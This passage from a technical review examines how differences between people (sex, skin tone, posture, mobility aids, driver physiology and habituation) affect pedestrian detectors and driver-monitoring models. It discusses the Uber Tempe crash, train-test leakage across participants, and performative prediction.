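Lighting matters more for the gap between men and women than for the gap between children and adults. By day, the detectors missed men and women about equally often, at 17.2% and 17.3%. At night, the rates were 33.2% and 36.6%, and six of the eight detectors missed significantly more women. Clothing, height or where people were walking could explain this. The gap between children and adults was 22.5 points in daylight and 25.5 at night. The ratio of the children's miss rate to the adults' fell from 2.2 to 1.7, because the detectors missed so many more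 adults in the dark. The night figures for children are uncertain, since the data set recorded entirely at night contains only 68 children. Rain raised the miss rate by about 11 points for both children and adults.

### Skin tone

The first version of the paper by Li and colleagues reported that detectors had a miss rate 7.5 points higher for people with darker skin. In the revised version, the rate is 0.4 points lower for them, so the original title no longer describes the results. Both versions list the same eight detectors and the same 3,513 skin-tone labels, so the change must come from how the researchers ran or scored the detectors. Three of the eight now have significantly lower miss rates for people with darker skin, by 2.2 to 3.9 points, and the other five show no significant difference.

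The skin-tone labels come from Wilson, Hoffman and Morgenstern (2019), in *Predictive Inequity in Object Detection*. They divided pedestrians in BDD100K, an American driving data set, into two groups by the Fitzpatrick scale, which doctors use to describe how skin reacts to sunlight. They used only people whose bounding boxes covered at least 10,000 pixels, because labels for smaller figures were inconsistent. They then tested eight detectors on a separate part of the data, which had 387 people with lighter skin and 100 with darker skin. They measured average precision, the same kind of score as in the RoboTaxi comparison.

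With a required overlap of 50%, the average scores were 92.0 for lighter skin and 91.4 for darker skin. With a required overlap of 75%, they were 67.1 and 55.9. Li and colleagues used 50%, and at that threshold both studies found almost no difference. The larger gap at 75% may reflect a difference in how tightly the boxes fit.

A poorly fitting box can lead to a wrong estimate of distance. If a person 30 m away is 100 pixels tall in the image, and the detector's box has the right width but leaves out the bottom 25 pixels, the overlap is 75%. Software that estimates distance from the height of the box would place the person at 40 m. With an overlap of 50%, it would place them at 60 m, and the test would still count the person as detected. Many cars have other ways to estimate distance, such as lidar.

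Wilson and colleagues checked several explanations for the gap at the stricter overlap:

- **Occlusion.** Without the partly hidden people, the gap grew slightly, from 11.2 to 12.5 points.
- **Time of day.** One detector, trained on BDD100K itself, had a gap of 6.3 points overall and 5.5 by day. At night it scored higher on people with darker skin, but there were only 15 of them.
- **Weight in training.** Tripling the weight of people with darker skin raised that detector's score on them from 53.5 to 58.3. Its score on the others rose too, from 59.8 to 63.4, so most of the gap remained.

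The sample is too small to establish a gap. Wilson and colleagues calculate that a score based on 100 people can be off by as much as 17 points. All eight detectors did better on lighter skin at the stricter overlap, but they were all tested on the same 100 people, so their agreement is weaker evidence than eight independent tests would be. If those 100 happened to stand where people are hard to detect, every detector would score lower.

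### People who are rare in the data

Data for calculating miss rates are scarce for people who use wheelchairs, walkers or canes. *PMMA* (2026), which presents a data set of mobility-aid users filmed in a car park at Polytechnique Montréal, finds that earlier data sets seldom identify them. Common driving data sets label them as pedestrians or not at all, and one earlier data set devoted to them comes from inside a hospital. A tester cannot calculate a separate miss rate for these people without a separate label, however many images there are.

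A few examples aren't enough, because wheelchairs vary. Some have large wheels at the sides, others have small wheels under a motor, and bags or a companion can hide much of either kind. *Benchmarking Deep Learning Models for Wheelchair Configuration Classification* (2026) presents 467 photographs for testing models that identify the type of wheelchair so that an automated vehicle can prepare for boarding. It warns that a model trained on pictures from the web may learn the texture of particular devices or the backgrounds rather than the wheelchair type. Such a model would do well on more pictures from the same source but could fail in the street.

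Mobility aids can also change the right answer. *Passable for Whom?* (2026) analyses survey data in which users of five kinds of mobility aid judged from photographs whether they could get past barriers on pavements. At least 80% of respondents agreed in only 36 of the 260 combinations of photograph and aid. For one photograph, cane users largely agreed, while manual wheelchair users were split. Disagreement among users of the same aid is concept shift between individuals, and adding the type of aid to the model's input would not remove it. The model would need information about the individual, such as their strength or how much risk they accept.

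### Posture and hidden legs

Posture changes from one second to the next, but it can affect detection as much as many lasting differences do. Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, using data on 194,909 pedestrians from 31 European cities. They calculated posture automatically from the data's record of where 17 points on each body, such as knees and wrists, were and whether each was visible. For example, they counted the legs as together if both knees were nearly straight and the legs formed an angle of no more than 10 degrees, with some allowance for crossed legs.

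They ran eight detectors and kept every box with a confidence score of at least 0.25. The average miss rate was 22.5%, with these differences between groups:

| Harder case | Easier case | Difference in miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| Hip, knee or ankle hidden | same point visible | 21.1 points |
| Shoulder, elbow or wrist hidden | same point visible | 12.2 points |
| Eye, ear or nose hidden | same point visible | 4.7 points |
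| Legs together | legs apart or knees bent | 6.8 points |
| Side view | back view | 6.3 points |
| Arms straight | elbow bent | 4.9 points |
| Side view | front view | 3.0 points |

The differences are a problem for traffic safety. A person crossing in front of the car usually appears from the side, and parked cars are more likely to hide people's legs than their heads. People waiting to cross tend to stand with their legs together.

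The size of the figures does not explain these results. When Khoshkdahan and colleagues repeated the analysis with only the larger half, those over 110 pixels tall, every difference kept its direction, and the average differences for posture changed by less than 1.5 points. Rarity does not explain the results well either. Straight arms were three times as common as bent ones in these data but harder to detect, and back views were the rarest of the three views but the easiest to detect, though the training data may have had different proportions.

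Occlusion may explain part of the difference between leg postures. People waiting at a crossing often stand in groups or behind street furniture, so people with their legs together may also be more occluded. Comparing only fully visible people would separate the two effects.

The differences were smaller in better detectors but did not disappear. At a confidence threshold of 0.5, Cascade R-CNN missed 8.1% of all pedestrians, and its miss rate differed by 2.1 points between pedestrians with their legs together and those with their legs apart. YOLOv12-X, a general-purpose detector, missed 27.5% and had a gap of 14.8 points. When Khoshkdahan and colleagues further trained a smaller version of YOLOv12 on pedestrian images, its leg and arm gaps narrowed, but its gap between front and side views widened.

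### Gestures and local custom

A model must detect a traffic officer, recognise that this person directs traffic, unlike others in the road, and then interpret the gesture. Uniforms differ between countries, so an unfamiliar one is a shift in the inputs. The meaning of a gesture can also shift, because a raised arm may be an officer's order to stop or a pedestrian's attempt to hail a taxi. The person's uniform, position in the junction and next movement help to distinguish the two, but a model that receives only a cropped image of the arm has none of these clues.

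Even the gesture may not be visible. In Khoshkdahan and colleagues' data, wrists and eyes were among the points most often hidden, out of sight in nearly half of the pedestrians. Officers try to be seen, so the share should be lower for them. But a cyclist's hand signal or a pedestrian's glance at traffic may often not appear in the image.

When a trajectory predictor is moved to another country, engineers can correct for some of the changes in advance. Where traffic keeps to the left, a person stepping off the nearer kerb enters from the left side of the image, and engineers can produce many such examples by mirroring recordings from countries that drive on the right. The mirrored recordings still show the customs of the country where they were made, however. In the example of the two towns, a model that always predicts that people at the kerb will wait is wrong 20% of the time in the old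 town and 60% in the new one. If the model also receives its location, the inputs from the two towns differ, and it can learn a different prediction for each if it is trained on recordings from both.

Tests across cities rarely isolate the effect of local behaviour. *Forecasting the Past*, for instance, used one data set in which both the cities and the weather changed. If predictions get worse on such data, the cause could be the shape of the streets, rain on the sensors or how people behave. Isolating behaviour would require comparing similar junctions in two places, in similar weather and with the same sensors.

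Local customs may also change because of the machine. Pedestrians who learn that automated cars always stop may begin to step out in front of them. A predictor trained on recordings from the first months would then overestimate how often pedestrians wait, even in the town where the recordings were made.

### A person walking a bicycle in Tempe

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, an automated Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was walking a bicycle across the road away from any crosswalk. The car's sensors detected her in time, but the system misjudged what she was and where she was going. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) describes its investigation of the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

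According to the NTSB, the road was dry and lit by street lamps. WNYC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian* (2019) describes the car as a modified Volvo that combined radar, lidar and a camera. According to passages from the NTSB report in Streetsblog (2019), the system sensed Herzberg nearly six seconds before the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian, alternating instead between a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object.

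The system predicted an object's path based on its class. It predicted that a vehicle or a bicycle would follow its lane, and assigned no goal to an unknown object. None of these predictions fits a person walking across the lanes, so the prediction was still wrong after every change of class.

Each reclassification also destroyed information. *Blind Spot*, an article on the crash, explains that the system reset its tracking whenever it reclassified her. More frames can correct a momentary error only if the system connects them, since a tracker calculates speed from successive positions. Someone walking at 1.4 m/s moves 2.8 m in two seconds, from which the tracker can predict another 4.2 m over the next three. If the software discards the earlier positions, it has only the present one and cannot tell a walking person from a stationary object.

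*Blind Spot* also describes the last moments before impact. With 1.5 seconds left, Herzberg was partly in the car's lane, and the system treated her as stationary and planned to steer around her. Shortly afterwards, it reclassified her as a moving bicycle on a collision course and abandoned the plan. With 1.2 seconds left, the car was still travelling at 40 mph (64 km/h) and had about 21 m to stop, which is roughly the distance a car needs to brake hard to a stop from that speed on a dry road, not counting reaction time.

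The NTSB traced the missing classification to where she was crossing: "The system design did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians." The design assumed that pedestrians would cross only where local rules allowed. A calculation illustrates how strong such an assumption can be, though Uber's software need not have worked this way. Suppose a pedestrian is five times as likely as another object to produce the sensor readings. At a crosswalk, where the system treats both as equally common, the odds are 5 to 1 for a pedestrian. Elsewhere, if it treats pedestrians as one-twentieth as common as other objects, the same readings give odds of 4 to 1 against a pedestrian.

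Uber later told the NTSB that its revised software would have identified Herzberg correctly and started braking more than four seconds before the original impact, according to Fortune (2019). This is the company's own claim about a case its engineers had already studied, so it does not show how the software would handle another person whose appearance and route its designers had not considered.

### Robots among people indoors

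Indoor robots have no lanes or crosswalks to help them predict where people will go. Kong, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *The RoboSense Challenge*, report on a 2025 competition that included navigation among people in simulated homes, shops and offices. The robot used a camera that records colour and depth, and had to get within 20 cm of a goal while up to six people moved around. The main results, for the organisers' starting model, Falcon, and the winning team, Are Ivan, were:

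| Measure | Falcon | Are Ivan |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in which the robot reached the goal | 54.0% | 66.0% |
| Runs with a collision with a person | 39.2% | 32.4% |
| Time at least 0.5 m from everyone | 86.3% | 86.3% |

Even the winner's robot hit someone in about one run in three. The personal-space score does not show the difference between the two robots, because it averages over time. If a collision and the approach to it take 5 seconds of a 100-second run, the robot can still score 95%. The final ranking combined success, directness of the route and personal space, with no separate term for collisions. Team MW had the lowest collision rate, 30.8%, but finished behind the five winning teams because its robot reached the goal less often.

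Keeping the required distance does not ensure that a robot reaches its goal. In the preliminary round, the robot from another team, CityU-ASL, kept that distance 92.1% of the time, more than any other robot, but reached its goal in only 19% of runs.

The simulated people all avoided collisions using the same algorithm, ORCA, in which each person chooses a speed and direction assuming that others will do their share to avoid a collision. The competition therefore varied the rooms, the number of people and their routes, but not how people avoided each other. A child who runs up to the robot, or an adult absorbed in a phone, does not follow ORCA's rule.

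## How do differences between drivers change what a driver-monitoring model sees?

A driver-monitoring model has to estimate states that no sensor records directly, such as whether the driver is drowsy, distracted or ready to take the wheel. It infers these from signals such as eyelid movement, hand position and heartbeat. Drivers differ both in these signals and in how those signals relate to their state.

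### From eyelids and heartbeats to a state of mind

Cabin cameras record the driver's face and sometimes the hands and feet. Rangesh, Deo and colleagues (2021), in *Autonomous Vehicles that Alert Humans to Take-Over Controls*, put cameras for all three in a Tesla Model S. Their software reduces each frame to probabilities for which of eight zones the driver is looking at, what each hand is doing and holding, and where the foot is. A second model uses two seconds of these probabilities to estimate how long the driver would need to take control of the car. It never receives the video, so it can't correct the mistake if the software fails to detect a phone in the driver's hand.

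Drowsiness models often measure how far the eyes are open. The eye aspect ratio uses six points around the eye, with $p_1$ and $p_4$ at the corners and the other four on the lids:

$$\text{EAR} = \frac{|p_2 - p_6| + |p_3 - p_5|}{2\,|p_1 - p_4|}$$

The ratio falls towards zero as the eye closes. *A Subject-Independent Temporal Framework for Behavioural Eye-Based Driver Drowsiness Detection* (Ajayi, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) used 0.21 as the threshold for a closed eye. A driver whose ratio is 0.30 with open eyes reaches that threshold when the lids are 30% of the way down. A driver with narrower eyes, whose ratio is 0.22 with open eyes, is already close to the threshold when wide awake.

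Wristbands and chest electrodes record the intervals between heartbeats, which vary with stress and drowsiness. Even recordings without motion artefacts would differ from person to person.

Some differences between drivers last for years, such as the shape of the eyes, resting heart rate and the ability to switch quickly between tasks. In *Highly automated driving* (2025), a model used tests of drivers' attention and mental control, taken outside the simulator, to predict whether they would succeed at a takeover. It was right in 70.8% of cases, against about 50% for guessing. It recognised 79.4% of the successes but only 60.4% of the failures, so these abilities help predict takeover success but leave much of it unexplained.

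Other changes happen within one driver over minutes, through fatigue, stress or a second task such as texting. These are mostly the changes the model should detect. The model has to respond to a heart rate that has fallen but ignore one that is always low, and a single reading isn't enough to distinguish them.

In recordings by Rangesh and colleagues, drivers who had their eyes closed or were looking at their lap took over quickly, mainly because they were only pretending to be asleep. A model trained on these recordings could learn that closed eyes predict a fast takeover, which would be badly wrong for a driver who really is asleep. This is an example of concept shift, where the correct output for the same input changes.

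Two drowsy drivers may also differ in their bodily responses, depending on whether a dull drive or a lack of sleep made them drowsy, according to *Towards Generalizable Drowsiness Monitoring with Physiological Sensors* (2025). In an experiment described by Ansar and Farooq (2024) in *Decoding Driver Takeover Behaviour in Conditional Automation with Immersive Virtual Reality*, drivers took over from the automation best at a moderate workload and worse at a very low or very high one. Whether a sign of rising workload points to a better or worse takeover therefore depends on how busy the driver already is.

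Training labels also depend on how drowsiness is defined. *Towards Generalizable Drowsiness Monitoring* notes that the European Union recognises a self-rating scale as its criterion for drowsiness, while some Chinese standards use blinking and yawning. A driver who feels sleepy but doesn't yawn could therefore be labelled drowsy in one data set and alert in another, even if the sensor readings were identical.

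### DeepTake

DeepTake is a neural network that predicts how a driver will respond to a takeover request, an automated car's signal for the driver to resume control. Pakdamanian, Sheng and colleagues (2021) trained it on data from a simulator study. They recruited 20 people aged 18 to 30 through their university, none of whom had used an automated vehicle before, and analysed the data from 17 because the other three recordings had too many gaps.

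The simulator consisted of a 30-inch monitor, a gaming steering wheel and pedals. While the simulated car drove itself along a rural highway, participants talked to the experimenter, used their phones, read articles on a tablet or solved arithmetic problems. They took over by pressing two buttons on the wheel at the same time. Each person completed three trials of 15 events each: six correct hazard warnings, three hazards without a warning and six false alarms.

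The network receives data only from the ten seconds before each event:

| Source | Inputs |
|---|---|
| Eye-tracking glasses | gaze position, pupil size, length and order of fixations |
| Heart-rate sensor | three measures of how much the intervals between beats vary |
| Skin-conductance sensor | number and height of peaks |
| Questionnaires | gender, perceived workload, perceived stress |
| Current task | conversation, phone, reading or arithmetic |
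| Simulated car | speed, lane position, distance to the hazard, steering wheel and pedals |

Pakdamanian and colleagues' model has three hidden layers with 23, 14 and 8 units. They trained a separate version for each of three predictions, using the same inputs and hidden-layer structure but different weights and outputs. Because some classes were rare, they added artificial examples with SMOTE, which creates new points between similar existing ones.

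| Prediction | Classes | DeepTake's accuracy | Best of six other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intention | presses the buttons, or does not | 96% | 92% |
| Time | under 2.6 s, 2.6 to 6.1 s, over 6.1 s | 93% | 73% |
| Quality | stays in the blocked lane, moves over by one lane, moves too far | 83% | 82% |

DeepTake's large advantage is in takeover time. Its one-point lead in quality is about 8 of the 765 events, too few to show that it is better on that measure. When Pakdamanian and colleagues divided takeover time into five classes, accuracy fell to 77%.

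The reported total of about two million observations counts 2,560 sensor samples for each event. The relevant sample size for judging how well the model works on other people is the number of drivers, which is 17. If accuracy varied between drivers with a standard deviation of 10 points, the average over 17 of them would have a standard error of $10/\sqrt{17} \approx 2.4$ points, however many samples each person supplied. The drivers were also all young people from one university, so their results provide little evidence of how well the model would work for a driver of 70.

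### Who was in the test data?

How to interpret a model's accuracy depends on whether it was trained on the same people it is tested on. Suppose a drowsiness data set has ten drivers, five of whom are drowsy in 90% of their frames and five in 10%. If testers split the frames at random between training and test data, a model can score 90% by recognising each face and answering with that driver's usual state. Such a model has learnt nothing about drowsiness and would do no better than chance with an eleventh driver.

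DeepTake's inputs would make individual drivers easy to recognize. A person's gender and questionnaire scores change little or not at all within a trial, and together they could identify one participant among 17. The network could then learn that this person tends to press the buttons quickly.

Pakdamanian and colleagues took a precaution against this in their ten-fold cross-validation, which divides the data into ten folds and tests on each in turn after training on the other nine. They write that they checked participants' identifiers and kept each person's data in one fold, so nobody was in both the training and the test data. With 17 people, each fold would then contain one or two.

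It is less clear that the headline accuracies of 96%, 93% and 83% come from this procedure. According to the paper, the cross-validation kept participants apart and used the training data. But the paper also describes a random split of all labelled data into 70% for training, 15% for validation and 15% for testing, without mentioning participants. A random 15% would be about 115 events, and almost everyone in that test set would also be in the training set. For takeover quality, the paper gives an accuracy of 83.4% in one place and 87.2% in another, where it discusses results averaged over the ten folds. The two figures may come from different tests or from different ways of averaging. The headline figures are therefore not established as accuracies on unseen drivers.

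*Challenges of Driver Drowsiness Prediction* (2021), a review, found that studies of general models often put data from the same person in both the training and test sets. *The Effects of Individual Differences, Non-Stationarity, and the Importance of Data Partitioning* describes an example with brain-wave recordings (EEG) from 12 people in a driving simulator. Each person contributed 300 one-second segments in a normal state and 300 when fatigued. A random split put half of all segments in the training set, which therefore contained an average of 300 segments from each person in the test set. The normal segments also came from five consecutive minutes early in the drive and the fatigued ones from the last five minutes, so the model could have distinguished the two states by a slow change in the electrodes' contact with the skin rather than by fatigue.

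Testers can prevent the mixing by assigning whole people, rather than segments, to the training or test set. *Bidirectional Temporal Dynamics Modeling for EEG-based Driving Fatigue Recognition* (2026) does this with data sets of 23 and 11 people. It also runs a separate test within each person, so results across people can be compared with results within one person.

### Drivers the model has never met

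Kundinger and colleagues (2020), in *Assessment of the Potential of Wrist-Worn Wearable Sensors for Driver Drowsiness Detection*, made that comparison with heart data. Thirty people, half of them aged 20 to 25 and half 65 to 70, monitored a simulated automated car for 45 minutes. Two raters judged their drowsiness from video, and software searched the video for long eye closures. Usable data from both a wristband and chest electrodes (ECG) remained for 27 people. The first test mixed everyone's data. The second trained on 26 people and tested on the remaining one, repeating this for each person. These are three of the nine classifiers:

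| Classifier | Wristband, drivers mixed | Wristband, new driver | ECG, drivers mixed | ECG, new driver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | 92.1% | 55.4% | 97.3% | 65.7% |
| Random forest | 91.6% | 62.4% | 97.4% | 70.6% |
| Decision stump | 77.6% | 73.4% | 81.4% | 78.9% |

The decision stump applies one threshold to one measurement, so it can hardly memorise individual drivers. Its accuracy was mediocre in the mixed test but fell only a few points on new drivers, where it was the most accurate classifier. The nearest-neighbour classifier gives each new reading the label of the most similar stored reading, which works very well if both came from the same person.

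Even the stump's result is less useful than it appears, because about 79% of the wristband readings and 81% of the ECG readings came from drivers who were not drowsy. A model that always answered "not drowsy" would be right about that often without detecting any drowsy drivers.

The mixed test also overstates how well a personal model could perform. Each reading summarised five minutes of heartbeats, and a new reading began every two seconds, so neighbouring readings shared 298 of their 300 seconds. Randomly assigning readings to the training and test sets therefore put near-copies of the test data into the training data. Part of the fall from 92% to 55% comes from removing these near-copies, and the rest comes from differences between people. Training on someone's first drive and testing on a later one would separate the two causes.

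Camera-based models also perform poorly on drivers they weren't trained on. Ajayi and colleagues trained models on video of three people and tested them on a fourth, using 65,929 frames in all. The highest average accuracy was 57.6%. The model they chose for closer study, a random forest that received 30 frames at a time, averaged 55.6%, compared with 53.0% for always predicting "drowsy". It detected 94% of the drowsy sequences from one driver, but more than half of its alarms for that driver were false. For another driver, it detected 56% of the drowsy sequences.

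Ajayi and colleagues mention a much larger model that reached 96.2% on the same data set, with a split that did not explicitly separate drivers. That model processed whole videos, while theirs received only four measurements of eye opening, so the split alone can't account for the difference. Their result also rests on only four drivers, so one person with an unusual face would make up a quarter of it.

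Accuracy can also drop sharply for reasons other than new drivers. In *Comparison of Lightweight Methods for Vehicle Dynamics-Based Driver Drowsiness Detection*, Nakagama, Ishii and Yoshizoe (2025) rebuilt three detectors that infer drowsiness from steering and other movements of the car, and tested them on simulator data from 82 people. One detector had a published accuracy of 98%. It reached 97% in a set-up close to the original, which they suspected let test data influence the training, but only 65% with a standard split. Their own random forest reached 88%. These results are a strong reason to doubt the 98%, although the study was not an exact repetition because its labels came from EEG instead of the original self-ratings.

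Real driving gives a better comparison between drivers a model has trained on and drivers it hasn't. For *BATON*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) recorded 205 hours of everyday trips by 173 drivers in cars with partial automation, and ran their tests on the recordings of 150 of them. In one task, a model uses five seconds of data to predict whether the driver will switch the automation on within the next three. The score is the area under the precision-recall curve, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a model finds more of these moments with fewer false alarms. Random guessing would score about 0.15. Gradient-boosted decision trees scored 0.236 on drivers absent from the training data. Models that had trained on a driver's earlier trips scored 0.454 to 0.465 on that driver's later ones.

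Knowing the driver helped much less with a second task, detecting that someone was about to switch the automation off, where it added only about 0.05. The most informative signals for this task were braking and steering, and pressing the brake probably means much the same in everyone. When Wang and colleagues removed those signals and ended each recording at least a second before the driver acted, the scores were 0.056 to 0.070, barely above the 0.035 expected from guessing. Their models could detect a takeover as it began but could hardly predict one from the driver's face, the road and the car's motion.

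Only 4 of the 150 drivers recorded more than one vehicle model, so the benefit of training on a driver's data includes the benefit of training on data from that driver's car. Wang and colleagues also tested on unfamiliar vehicle models. Most of the drivers in that test must have been unfamiliar too, yet the decision trees scored 0.360, well above the 0.236 they scored in the test on unfamiliar drivers. Part of the difference between any two of these scores may therefore depend on which people and trips happened to be in each test.

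### How long do drivers need?

A model's errors matter most when they affect how early the car warns the driver. Pakdamanian and colleagues cite studies with average takeover times ranging from 0.87 seconds (to brake) to 19.8 seconds (after a countdown), and 40 seconds to stabilise the vehicle. Much of this range comes from what the researchers timed and how urgent the situation was. Pakdamanian and colleagues also cite a meta-analysis of 129 studies, which found that drivers took over faster when the situation was urgent, when they were not using a handheld device, and when they could hear or feel the warning.

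Rangesh and colleagues counted every takeover as complete when the driver's eyes were on the road, the hands on the wheel and a foot on a pedal. They recorded 1,375 takeovers by 89 people on a real road under controlled traffic conditions. Drivers usually took longest to get their hands on the wheel. Texting, phone calls, counting coins and reading led to longer takeovers than talking to a passenger or using the car's touchscreen. Drivers doing those four slower tasks also took longer to put a foot on a pedal, although none of the tasks involves the feet.

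Their model's average error was 0.91 seconds on test data. The test recordings were separate from the training recordings, which doesn't by itself mean that the drivers were new. Rangesh and colleagues propose handing over control only if

$$T_{\text{takeover}} + \varepsilon < T_{\text{collision}},$$

where $T_{\text{takeover}}$ is the predicted takeover time, $T_{\text{collision}}$ is the time left before a collision and $\varepsilon$ is a margin for the manoeuvre itself. The margin also has to cover the prediction error. If the errors followed a normal distribution around zero, an average error of 0.91 seconds would correspond to a standard deviation of 1.14 seconds. Covering 95% of drivers would take an extra 1.9 seconds, and covering 99% would take 2.7. At 110 km/h, a car travels 58 m in 1.9 seconds. The real margin should probably be longer, because a driver can be many seconds late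 but not many seconds early, and the model's errors were larger for the more distracting tasks.

Present rules set fixed times for drivers to take over from automated systems. Mostafavi, Xu and colleagues (2026) report in *Learning From Drivers* that UN Regulation No. 157 sets a minimum transition time of four seconds for automated lane-keeping systems. They also cite evidence that older drivers react more slowly and control the car less steadily after a takeover. In a virtual-reality study of 104 people, Ansar and Farooq measured an average reaction time of 2.63 seconds for takeovers that the car requested. Because participants knew a request would come, the researchers multiplied this by 1.35 to estimate an average of 3.55 seconds for surprised drivers. That estimate covers only the reaction, so a four-second transition would leave the average surprised driver less than half a second to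 steer or brake.

*Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling of Early-Stage Takeover in Shared-Control Driving* (2026) argues that the moments after a takeover are also hard to predict because the driver's mental state changes quickly in the first three seconds, often in ways that the training data did not contain. A static model may then prove "brittle and unreliable". A personal average would not help much, since the same driver changes from one second to the next.

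### One model for everyone, or one for each driver?

A personal model can remove stable differences between drivers by comparing each driver with their own normal state. Suppose that drowsiness lowers heart rate by 5 beats per minute, resting rates differ between people with a standard deviation of 10, and one person's readings vary with a standard deviation of 4. For a general model with one threshold for everyone, the total standard deviation is $\sqrt{10^2 + 4^2} \approx 10.8$, and the model is wrong about 41% of the time if alert and drowsy readings are equally common. Adjusting for each driver's resting rate leaves only the standard deviation of 4 and lowers the error rate to 27%.

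That gain depends on measuring the resting rate when the driver is alert. If someone gets into the car drowsy and the system measures their resting rate in the first few minutes, later drowsy readings will look normal. With the numbers above, the system would miss 73% of them. The system must also identify the driver, because two people who share a car may have very different resting rates.

Learning takeover times is slower because each request provides only one observation. A reasonable estimate starts with the average for all drivers and moves towards the individual's own average as data accumulate. The weight on the individual's average is

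$$w_n = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \sigma^2/n},$$

where $\tau$ is the standard deviation between drivers, $\sigma$ the standard deviation between one driver's takeovers and $n$ the number of takeovers so far. Suppose the general average is 3 seconds, $\tau$ is 1 second and $\sigma$ is 1.5 seconds. If a new driver's first takeover lasts 6 seconds, the weight is 0.31 and the estimate rises to 3.9 seconds. After nine takeovers that average 6 seconds, the weight is 0.8 and the estimate is 5.4 seconds. DeepTake's participants would have provided nine observations within one trial. On the road, where takeover requests should be much rarer, the same number could take months.

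Mostafavi and colleagues propose storing past takeovers together with the driver's age, gender, personality and trust in automation, as well as the task and the traffic. When the car next asks a driver to take over, it finds similar cases, reuses the time allowed in one of them and corrects it afterwards if the driver performed poorly. If the car allowed 6 seconds because an earlier driver needed 3, and the new driver needs 5, the allowance for the next such case rises to 8. When no case is similar enough, the car allows a default of 4 seconds. One risk is that the method may give a slow driver the time that suited a fast one, because it chooses the similar case with the best performance and counts faster takeovers as better. The researchers have not yet validated the system.

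Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *A Review of Methods for Predicting Driver Take-Over Time*, conclude that personalised prediction still has shortcomings, particularly in accounting for driving experience, cognitive ability and physiological responses. Evidence from BATON suggests that personalisation helps most where habits matter, such as when a driver decides to switch automation on, and little where the signal is a physical action. A new driver's first trips still require a general model, and Kundinger and colleagues suggest moving gradually from that to a personal one. This would also let a system keep some warnings the same for everyone. For example, a driver who closes both eyes for two seconds should get a warning even if this is normal for that driver.

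### Drivers get used to the car

Both kinds of model learn from past behaviour, which changes as drivers gain experience with automation. Ansar and Farooq found fewer slow reactions to takeover requests among people who had experienced control transitions before and were familiar with automated vehicles. Everyone in the DeepTake study was a beginner, and half the alarms they heard were false. An experienced owner might respond faster, or might have learnt to ignore the alarm.

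The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation funded by American insurers, worked with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to film 20 volunteers using partial automation for a month (Reagan, Teoh and colleagues, 2021, *Disengagement from Driving When Using Automation During a 4-Week Field Trial*). Ten drove a Range Rover Evoque with adaptive cruise control, which regulates speed and distance from the vehicle ahead. The other ten drove a Volvo S90 that also had Pilot Assist, which keeps the car in the centre of its lane.

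At first, the Volvo drivers behaved much the same with Pilot Assist as without it. After a month, they were more than twice as likely as at the start to show signs of disengagement with Pilot Assist, such as using a phone or taking both hands off the wheel. They were also more than 12 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel with Pilot Assist as when driving manually, partly because people rarely let go when no system is steering. A study that ended after a few days would have missed the change. The exact ratios are uncertain because the study covered only ten drivers and one car model.

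A 2024 IIHS study shows how drivers adapt to the monitor. Fourteen people who were new to Tesla's Autopilot drove a Model 3 for a month. Over roughly 12,000 miles with Autopilot on, they triggered 3,858 attention reminders, about one every three miles. The car used small forces on the steering wheel as its measure of attention, and about half of the reminders came when a driver had at least one hand on the wheel but had not moved it enough. Drivers learnt to respond quickly to the reminders, but over time they looked away and took their hands off the wheel more often around the time of a reminder.

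The monitor's reminders got drivers to respond, but they caused another concept shift by changing what the steering signal meant. A small movement of the wheel at first suggests that drivers are steering, but once they have learnt the system, it may only mean that they want the reminder to stop.

### When a prediction changes what it predicts

DeepTake suggests that a car could let drivers continue with other tasks as long as a neural network predicts that they would take over safely, and warn them if it doesn't. A driver who gets few warnings may become more absorbed in a film and take longer to respond than drivers did in the network's training data.

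Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) give a mathematical account of such feedback in *Performative Prediction*. Ordinary machine learning assumes a fixed distribution of data. In performative prediction, the distribution depends on the model in use. If $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ is the distribution of data $z$ that arises once people live with that model, and $\ell(z;\theta)$ is the model's loss, or error, on $z$. A model $\theta_S$ is performatively stable if

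$$\theta_S = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta_S)}\big[\ell(z;\theta)\big].$$

If engineers deploy the model, collect new data and retrain, they get the same model back, because it is the best model for the behaviour it causes.

In a small example, the model is one number $\theta$, the takeover time in seconds that the car predicts for every driver. When it predicts a short time, the car gives fewer warnings, drivers pay less attention and their real takeovers take longer. Say that the average real time is

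$$m(\theta) = 6 - 0.5\,\theta.$$

With squared error as the loss, retraining sets the prediction $\theta$ to the average of the latest data. Engineers start with a prediction of 2 seconds, learnt from attentive volunteers. On the road, drivers then need $6 - 0.5 \times 2 = 5$ seconds. The retrained model predicts 5, the car warns more, and drivers need 3.5. The next two rounds give 4.25 and 3.875, and the predictions eventually settle at the stable point of 4, where $\theta = 6 - 0.5\,\theta$.

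Retraining doesn't always settle. If drivers react more strongly, with $m(\theta) = 8.8 - 1.2\,\theta$, the stable point is still 4. But starting from 2, retraining gives predictions of 6.4, then 1.1, then 7.5, each further from 4. Perdomo and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions on the loss, repeated retraining converges if the data depend weakly enough on the model. In this example, "weakly enough" means that a one-second change in the prediction changes the real average by less than one second.

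A stable model is accurate on average for the drivers it has influenced, but it isn't necessarily safe. At the stable point in the example, the car correctly predicts that drivers need 4 seconds, whereas the original volunteers needed 2. If a hazard leaves only 3 seconds, the correct prediction doesn't prevent the crash. Perdomo and colleagues also define a performatively optimal model, which has the lowest prediction error once its own influence on the data is included. It can differ from the stable model, but the criterion is still prediction error, so engineers who want attentive drivers have to include attention or crash risk in the objective.

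The basic theory also assumes that the data depend only on the current model. The drivers in the IIHS studies changed their behaviour over weeks, and someone who has learnt to nudge the wheel will still know how to do it after the next update. A manufacturer could measure the effect by giving randomly chosen cars different warning rules and comparing their drivers over several months. Recordings made before the system was in use can't show this effect, however many drivers they include.

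## How is the variation measured before a test is designed?

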